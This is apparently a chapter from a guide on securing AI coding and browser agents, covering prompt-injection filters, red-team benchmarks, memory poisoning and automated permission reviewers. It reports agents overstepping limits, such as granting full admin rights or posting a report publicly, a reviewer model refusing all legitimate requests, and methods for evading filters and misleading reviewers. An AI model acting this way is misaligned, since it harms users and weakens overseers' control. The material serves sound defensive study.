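OpenAI's prediction therefore still looks right, even though the best agents have become much harder to hijack. An attacker can send the same email to any number of inboxes. At a success rate of 0.08%, a message that reached a million agents would hijack about 800. *Building Browser Agents* argues that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software. That is too strict as a general rule, since people accept some risk of fraud when they use these services themselves. But the risk is a good reason to keep an agent logged out of any account its task doesn't require.

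## Screening what the agent reads

Keeping an agent logged out protects accounts it doesn't need, but an agent that fixes a bug still has to read the bug report. In the running example, the report is an issue thread where anyone can comment, so an attacker could plant instructions in it. Developers therefore try to catch such instructions before the model reads them.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside text would keep the agent from doing its task. A maintainer might explain in the thread that the tests need a certain setting on Windows, and the agent should follow that advice. The same tool result also contains the stranger's request for the machine's access tokens. The harness can label the whole result as outside data, but the label is only more text in the model's input and doesn't separate the helpful comment from the hostile one. The model and any filter in front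 of it have to tell the comments apart by their meaning.

### How a guard model works

A guard model classifies text for another system. It is usually much smaller than the agent's model, because it may have to check everything the agent reads. When the tracker returns the issue thread, the harness holds the text and sends it to the guard model, sometimes with the developer's request for context. The guard model produces a score, typically an estimated probability that the text is an attack. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold and decides what happens next.

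Suppose the maintainer's advice scores 0.40 and the stranger's comment 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. But a third comment, in which a user quotes the stranger's text to warn others about it, might score 0.90. Any threshold low enough to block the attack would then also block the warning. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmless text, and raising it lets more attacks pass.

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one tool result in 10,000 contains an attack, a million results contain 100 attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless results would flag 90 of those attacks and about 10,000 harmless results, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

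Long inputs are also hard to screen. Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model from Meta, takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so a harness has to split a long thread into pieces. An attacker can try to spread an instruction over several pieces so that each looks harmless on its own.

A filter on tool results misses a hostile package's setup script, which runs without the model reading it. It also misses malicious prompts that users paste in, as in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise.

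### From chat filters to agent filters

The first widely used guardrails were for chatbots. In 2023 NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that let developers write out which topics a bot should discuss and how it should respond, then steered the conversation accordingly. Later that year Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply "safe" or "unsafe" according to a list of categories such as violence and criminal planning. Developers can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score and set their own threshold.

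These categories fit agents poorly. A request to forward last month's invoices to a new address contains nothing violent or obscene, and it would be harmless if the user had written it. It becomes an attack when it comes from someone with no right to give the agent instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, from 2024, addressed this by checking documents separately from the user's message.

Meta's LlamaFirewall followed in 2025 and was explicitly for agents. It combines Prompt Guard 2 with a scanner for insecure code and a second model that examines the agent's reasoning for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal. The scanner and the second model check what the agent produces after reading, which suggests Meta expected some attacks to get past Prompt Guard 2.

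Attacks have become harder to recognise by their wording. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI guidance from March 2026, the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. A filter that searches for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" will miss an attack written as a plausible note about a new invoicing procedure.

### Warning the agent or blocking the text

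Claude Code uses what Anthropic calls prompt-injection probes to scan file contents, web pages, command output and replies from outside tools before they reach the model. If a result looks like an attack, the probes leave it in place and add a warning that the agent should treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. Cowork always runs the probes, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

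A false alarm does little harm if it only produces a warning. If the probe flags the user who quoted the attack, the agent can still read the rest of the thread and fix the bug. A filter that blocked the result would withhold the bug report, and the agent might then look for the same text by another route. With false alarms as common as in the calculation above, blocking would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

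If a screening tool only attaches a warning to hostile text, the text still reaches the model. The warning is also just text, so a model that confuses data with instructions might disregard it. Blocking gives firmer protection when the detection is correct, because the model never receives the hostile instruction.

As an intermediate option, a harness can remove only the flagged passage, or let the agent read the text but suspend risky actions, as Chrome's classifier can. It can also give the text to a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower job, which returns a few structured facts to the main agent. Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than a raw web page, an attacker who hijacks the sub-agent gains that extra trust. Claude Code therefore has a classifier review the sub-agent's actions before its results go back. Here too, if the classifier flags something,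 Claude Code adds a warning but doesn't remove the results.

A warning seems the better default for a coding agent, because a sandbox and an action reviewer can still limit the damage if the agent ignores the warning. Blocking makes more sense for an unattended agent that can send money or messages and rarely needs any particular piece of outside text.

### What the Gray Swan scores measure

The best-known measure of resistance to these attacks is Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the month-long competition behind it, in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about one in 30, got an agent to break its rules. Attacks from the resulting benchmark had success rates near 100% against every agent in the study.

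Models have since become much better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. On the same benchmark, Anthropic reports rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% with one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

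A single-attempt score doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Further attempts help an attacker if the agent has the same small chance of failing on every task, but not if it always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the rest. Opus 4.7's result is between these extremes, but closer to the first.

Opus 4.5's failures were more concentrated. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, not 63%. Attempts apparently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. A company whose workflow resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios therefore faces a much higher risk than the average.

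TechFeed reports that a newer benchmark has replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Claude models had nearly saturated. The new benchmark covers only indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants text in something the agent reads. The September 2026 version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports that the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 1.0% overall, 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use.

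Scores depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Opus 5's 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic had also begun to include cases where a safety classifier passes the request to an older model, which may have contributed to the increase.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but it refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models in the comparison. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, has also improved at resisting injection.

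### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Developers tune their filters against known attacks, but a real attacker can study the filter and write new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including several filters, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

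Anthropic cites that paper and now also tests its models against Shade, an attack system that Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses. In the coding test, Shade trains on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. The table shows results for a stronger version of Shade that Gray Swan introduced in 2026, with the models' extended reasoning turned on.

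| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios breached without probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

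For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the attack success rate from roughly one in two attempts to one in eight, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes hardly helped Sonnet 5, perhaps because they missed the same attacks that worked on it, or because it paid less attention to the warnings. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

The results also show that safeguards can conflict, because a filter for one kind of harm can send an attacker to a weaker model. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier for dangerous hacking requests, which passes anything it flags to the older Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests in this test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 without probes came through it. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, since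 the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

The test conditions were deliberately harsh. Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, and Anthropic notes that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But an earlier computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, cited by VentureBeat, showed the same overall pattern. Safeguards cut the attacker's success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Google published results with and without safeguards, so most of the public evidence on how much filters help comes from Anthropic.

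### Why developers still use filters

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted security expert Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." If "secure" means that a determined attacker always fails, the Shade results suggest that Schneier's statement is still true. Defenders reply that a filter can be worth having even if it doesn't meet that standard, because it makes attacks take more effort and other layers can catch what it misses.

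Forcing an attacker to make more attempts helps only if failed ones have consequences. If the harness records every attempt it detects and somebody investigates, eight attempts are much riskier than two. If nobody looks at the records, the attacker will only need a little more time. An attacker can also download an open guard model such as Llama Guard and test attacks on it without alerting a defender. Anthropic runs its probe on its own servers, which makes this harder, but an attacker can still open an account and experiment on their own agent.

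The argument about layers has better support. An attack on Claude Code in auto mode succeeds only if the planted text gets past the probe, changes what the agent does and leads to an action that a separate reviewer approves without seeing the text. In Anthropic's browser test, these layers together cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of attempts to none. The test didn't measure the probe's and the reviewer's contributions separately. It also reused attacks written against an older model, so an attacker who designed one text to defeat both layers might do better.

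### Instructions that stay in memory

Filters usually check text as it arrives, but agents increasingly keep notes between sessions, in a product's built-in memory, the working files of scheduled agents, and project files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which contains standing instructions for Claude Code. Anthropic warns that an injection in any of these loads again each time the agent starts. This is known as memory poisoning. *Agents of Chaos*, a series of stress tests on agents, included injection through memory and outside files.

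Suppose the stranger's comment doesn't mention tokens. It says that the project now downloads its packages from a new address, and suggests adding this to the project's instructions. The agent adds the new address to `CLAUDE.md` and fixes the bug. Nothing harmful has happened yet. A week later, a colleague's agent loads the file and installs a package from the attacker's server.

By then, the attacker's text has moved from a tool result, which the agent has some reason to distrust, to a file of instructions it is supposed to follow. The agent has also reworded the text, so a filter trained on typical attacks may no longer recognise it. The agent may then follow the attacker's instruction in any new session.

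Anthropic expects that harnesses will need to scan stored text when a session starts. Scanning text when the agent saves it would also help, because the harness can still identify the outside text the agent has just read. A harness could record that source with each note and ask the user before saving a stranger's suggestion as a standing instruction. Without that record, cleanup is difficult, because deleting the stranger's comment from the issue thread leaves the agent's version in the project file and in every copy a colleague has downloaded.

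## Approving actions: from human prompts to automated reviewers

Scanning what an agent reads and remembers will miss some planted instructions, and an agent can also overstep without anyone misleading it. The harness can still check an action after the model requests it and before it runs. Coding agents at first asked the user to approve the action, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving that decision to a second model.

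### Why permission prompts wore out

In its original mode, Claude Code shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. The developer in the running example might approve a package installation, several test runs and the push to the new branch. After perhaps twenty harmless requests, the developer sees a similar-looking one to delete a list of branches on the shared server.

The 93% approval rate for these requests dates from March 2026, and in August Anthropic put it at 97%. Such high rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of what it checks. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous, but they have read it. This supports asking people to approve a whole piece of work,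 or its staged consequences, instead of each command.

Experienced users seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to Anthropic, they let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This approach works only while someone is watching who can tell when the agent is going wrong.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that many such rules cover every command beginning with `python` or `node`. Those rules permit almost anything, because a short Python program can delete files or upload them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI. One settings file there always allowed `codex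 exec --yolo`, which starts another agent with no approvals and no sandbox.

A process sandbox is a safer way to reduce the number of prompts. It cut them by 84% in Claude Code, because a command doesn't need approval if the operating system already confines its effects.

Even an attentive user can't refuse an action that runs before the prompt appears, as with the flaw that let a project's settings run commands before the developer agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic now advises anyone building a similar tool to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet.

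### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to spare people constant prompts is to have them write a permission policy once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as replying to an invitation and booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

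Some participants approved every action individually, and others decided only on the ten actions a model had flagged. The rest began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private data.

People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved everything individually and 54% for people who had the model's help. The difference between the 40% and 54% groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had explicitly approved 133.

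Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. It is less clear why people who had written rules were more willing to approve actions afterwards. Perhaps they felt the rules had already dealt with the risky cases.

In the model-assisted group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. This result matters just as much for coding agents, because a reviewer that passes every hard case to a person depends on that person's answers.

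The experiment took about 11 minutes and involved no real accounts. Many people would welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan recruited some later participants only for the rule-writing group, so assignment was not fully random.

### What paid testers caught

To compare people with its automated reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no real effect.

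The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Adding a person to auto mode would have stopped few additional commands, since the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that it allowed.

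The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are, because the project was artificial and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Yan's participants did much better when they had only 18 actions to consider, each with a plain description. The comparison also favours auto mode, because a clearly dangerous command is the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the testers' ordinary commands auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic sells the product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Still, the artificial setting can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the setting was the same throughout each session.

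Data from real use points the same way, though it is weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions. Users also presumably chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

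### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It sorts each tool call into one of three tiers. The first covers read-only tools, such as file reading and search, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow. The second covers edits to project files, which run without review because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as one for `python`, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

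The classifier is a second model that works in two stages. It first gives a single yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, this time instructed to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one rarely runs.

Anthropic supplies the classifier with fixed instructions on how to interpret commands and consent. Three editable parts describe which systems to trust, what to block and what to exempt.

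Suppose the developer, while asking for the bug fix, adds "and tidy up the old branches". Claude lists the branches on the shared server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and requests their deletion. The default rules that Willison quoted in March list deleting remote branches as an action to block. The developer's request might override that rule, but the developer never mentioned the server, and under Anthropic's instructions anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier should therefore block the deletion. Claude receives the refusal as the tool's result, with an instruction not to work around it. It can then ask the developer, or delete only the copies on the laptop.

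The classifier has to judge what a command will do, even when the command looks harmless. If Claude writes a script into the project, the edit skips review, but the classifier considers the script's contents when Claude asks to run it. That should protect against the write-then-run trick described earlier for MCP tools.

Anthropic's examples from its own staff's use include two actions by Claude that auto mode blocked. In one, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

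### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that Claude's claims can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example a claim that the old branches all belong to the developer. It removes the tool output because hostile text can arrive there. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to some web address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask Claude to post passwords to a strange address.

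Without Claude's prose and tool output, the classifier lacks some useful information. If the user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that number in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. But when Anthropic tried including the prose and output, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's own framing had more influence. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

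Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps by having the harness collect facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination is public before a push. When facts are still missing, the classifier may block the action. For example, if Claude requests a forced deletion of a folder whose name appeared only in earlier output, Anthropic has the classifier block the deletion until Claude writes out the full path or the user names the folder.

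After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This keeps an agent from trying variations until one passes. In March, Claude Code ended the run at that point if no user was present. By autumn, Anthropic had changed it to keep the action blocked but let Claude continue working, so an unattended agent can keep trying variations.

### How often auto mode is wrong

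In March Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from employees' real work) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful second check reduces the number of blocked harmless actions from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught.

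The 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also overrepresent conspicuous mistakes, because Anthropic took it only from sessions where an employee had refused the overeager action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites history on the server.

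False alarms are easier to tolerate, since Claude usually finds another way to proceed, but they may be more common than they appear. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with about 26 actions would include a block even if no action was dangerous. About the same share of sessions included a block at the payroll company Gusto, and Anthropic presents that figure as evidence that auto mode is useful.

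In March, Anthropic judged auto mode to be a substantial improvement on running without checks, but arguably a step backwards from careful manual approval. The later experiments suggest that few people keep approving actions carefully for long.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works freely inside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as commands that need to leave the sandbox, edits outside the workspace and visits to new websites.

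Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

In the branch example, Codex needs approval even to delete a branch on the laptop, because its sandbox keeps the `.git` folder read-only. Deleting a branch on the server also requires network access. Both requests go to the reviewer, which has to determine which deletion the developer meant.

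The reviewer has more to go on than Anthropic's classifier does, as the table shows.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or a tool's normal permissions |
| Material the reviewer receives | User's messages, tool calls and some facts the harness collects | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool output |
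| Further checks | None of its own | Can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Auto-review can use tool output to confirm who created a branch. But that output may also include the stranger's comment from the issue thread, so an attacker could influence the reviewer as well as the agent. The agent's visible messages could also influence the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

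OpenAI measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denies, mostly on synthetic examples. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, although OpenAI considered many of the additional misses too minor to deny. On a hard benchmark for monitoring systems, recall was 96.1%, but that benchmark counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would reject any one action in it.

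OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 maintenance requests with clear goals but vague limits. The agent has to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up branches or stored files, and a reference answer specifies which jobs, services, branches or files it may touch. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the reference answer allowed (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

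One reason is that edits to project files are exempt from the classifier's review. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the usual command for cleaning up stored files was missing, Claude often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. In those tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the excessive actions. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions among the 160 it did judge, so the exemption isn't the main cause. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions among those 160.

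The exemption makes sense for source code, which a developer can review before using it, but less sense for a file that another system acts on immediately. Anthropic now covers part of this gap by having the classifier check commits and pushes for changes that would leak secrets or publish more than before.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. It then resubmitted the recorded actions to each reviewer, both with the original requests and with a sentence added to them stating the limits.

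| Product | Excessive actions missed during the tasks | Missed on resubmission, original request | Missed with limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The products' rates aren't directly comparable because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, but the effect of the added sentence is much clearer. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that restriction. The reviewer approved deleting a colleague's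 files, then blocked the same action when the restriction was added to the request.

With the original requests, the reviewers blocked legitimate and excessive actions at rates that didn't differ significantly, so they were in effect guessing. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, no agent proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks in the correct state, up from 25%.

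Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 excessive actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. In Claude Code, switching the reviewer to Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the careful second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. After the switch, the reviewer also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

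Yang and colleagues also tested whether reviewers should receive tool output, the main difference between Anthropic's design and OpenAI's, by having nine models review the same actions. Adding the output cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when limits were stated, but didn't help when they weren't (58% without the output, 62% with it). The benefit was greatest for cancelling jobs by number, where only earlier output shows who owns the job. Anthropic's reasons for withholding output still apply when an attacker may have written some of it, but the harness could supply facts such as a job's owner separately, as it already does with `git status`.

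An automated reviewer may approve an action even when it recognises that the user hasn't permitted it. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with stated limits, it rated 30 of the excessive actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible, though people affected by it, such as a colleague whose files had disappeared, might disagree.

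Vague instructions cause problems before a reviewer is involved. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), from some of the researchers behind AmPermBench, finds that agents from several developers overstep when a request leaves the action, the target or the scope unclear. The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask the user, but Anthropic notes that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

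At the other extreme, clear instructions can make the classifier too permissive. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences that limit agents' privileges, reports that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's own message contained the instruction to make it. This fits Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which an attacker's prompt came through an employee. For the most serious cases, Anthropic has introduced hard denies, which are actions the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

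### Tests with deliberate attacks

Auto mode does much better against plainly malicious actions. In a two-week pilot for Anthropic, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. When Apollo retested it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had access to and those it did not.

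The unseen attacks test that improvement better. On those, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. If the old classifier also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

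This comparison reflects differences between the models more than differences between the reviewers. Without a reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer, and Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of them. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into each company's browser extension.

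This zero result has the same limits as the one in Anthropic's browser test. With no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

Published miss rates range from under 6% to 81% for auto mode and from under 1% to 93% for Auto-review, mostly because testers counted different actions as dangerous.

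| Test | Reviewer | What made the action wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | Auto mode | It sent data somewhere it shouldn't go | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Auto mode | An attacker designed it to do harm | 7% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Auto mode | The command was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | Auto mode | It exceeded what the user had approved | 17% |
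| Ji and colleagues | Auto mode | It crossed a limit the request left vague | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | Auto mode | It usually broke a rule nobody had stated | 54% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review | It leaked data, weakened security or did irreversible damage | 9.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Auto-review | It usually broke a rule nobody had stated | 93% |

A reviewer needs little information about the user to detect that a stolen password is being sent to an unfamiliar address. Deciding whether an agent may delete a particular branch requires knowing who owns the branch and what the user meant, and the conversation often doesn't include that information. Ji and colleagues therefore say that their 81% reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

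It is arguably fair to blame a reviewer for breaking a rule it never received, because a careful colleague who was unsure whose files to delete would ask first. The AmPermBench results are best read as a measure of what happens when a request is ambiguous and nobody asks for clarification, while the lower figures describe how well reviewers recognise obvious danger. Neither predicts a particular company's overall miss rate, which depends on how often its employees give vague instructions and how much of its work can't be undone.

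### Whether a model should guard a model

On the day Anthropic introduced auto mode, Willison, a software developer, wrote that he was "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI" because they are non-deterministic. He would rather run coding agents in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections deterministically.

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 excessive actions with the same requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Because the classifier is non-deterministic, it may allow an action tomorrow that it blocks today, which makes it hard to promise that a particular accident won't happen.

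Willison also pointed out that auto mode allows `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which installs the Python packages on a project's list. If the list doesn't fix a package's version, the installer fetches the newest release, even if an attacker published it an hour earlier. Users of the LiteLLM package had faced such an attack that same morning. Other ways of approving commands share this problem, since a person or a fixed rule would probably have allowed the installation too. A sandbox helps by limiting what the package can do once it runs.

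The developers don't dispute that their reviewers make mistakes, but they argue that many people won't use the stricter alternatives. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to full access, where nothing in the environment stops a harmful command. A reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise run an agent with no checks.

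A sandbox also isn't enough in every case. Blocking all access to the shared server would stop the agent from pushing the bug fix, but if the sandbox allows access, something else has to distinguish a push from an unwanted deletion.

Codex's design largely addresses Willison's objection, because the sandbox handles more than 90% of actions and the reviewer decides only the exceptions. The objection applies more strongly to Claude Code, where users have to turn on the sandbox themselves. Without it, auto mode may be the only check on a shell command before it runs with all the developer's permissions.

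The developer in the running example could reduce the risk by adding "leave the server's branches alone" to the request. Auto mode's classifier treats a statement like this as a reason to block matching actions, even ones it would normally allow. However, the classifier finds the statement by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code compresses long conversations to save space. If compression removes the statement, the classifier can no longer apply it. For a limit that must hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces without using a model.

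## Rules enforced by code outside the model

Claude Code's deny rules are a simple example of a policy engine, a program that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. Because a policy engine is deterministic, its value depends on whether the people who write the rules anticipate what an agent might do.

### How a policy engine decides

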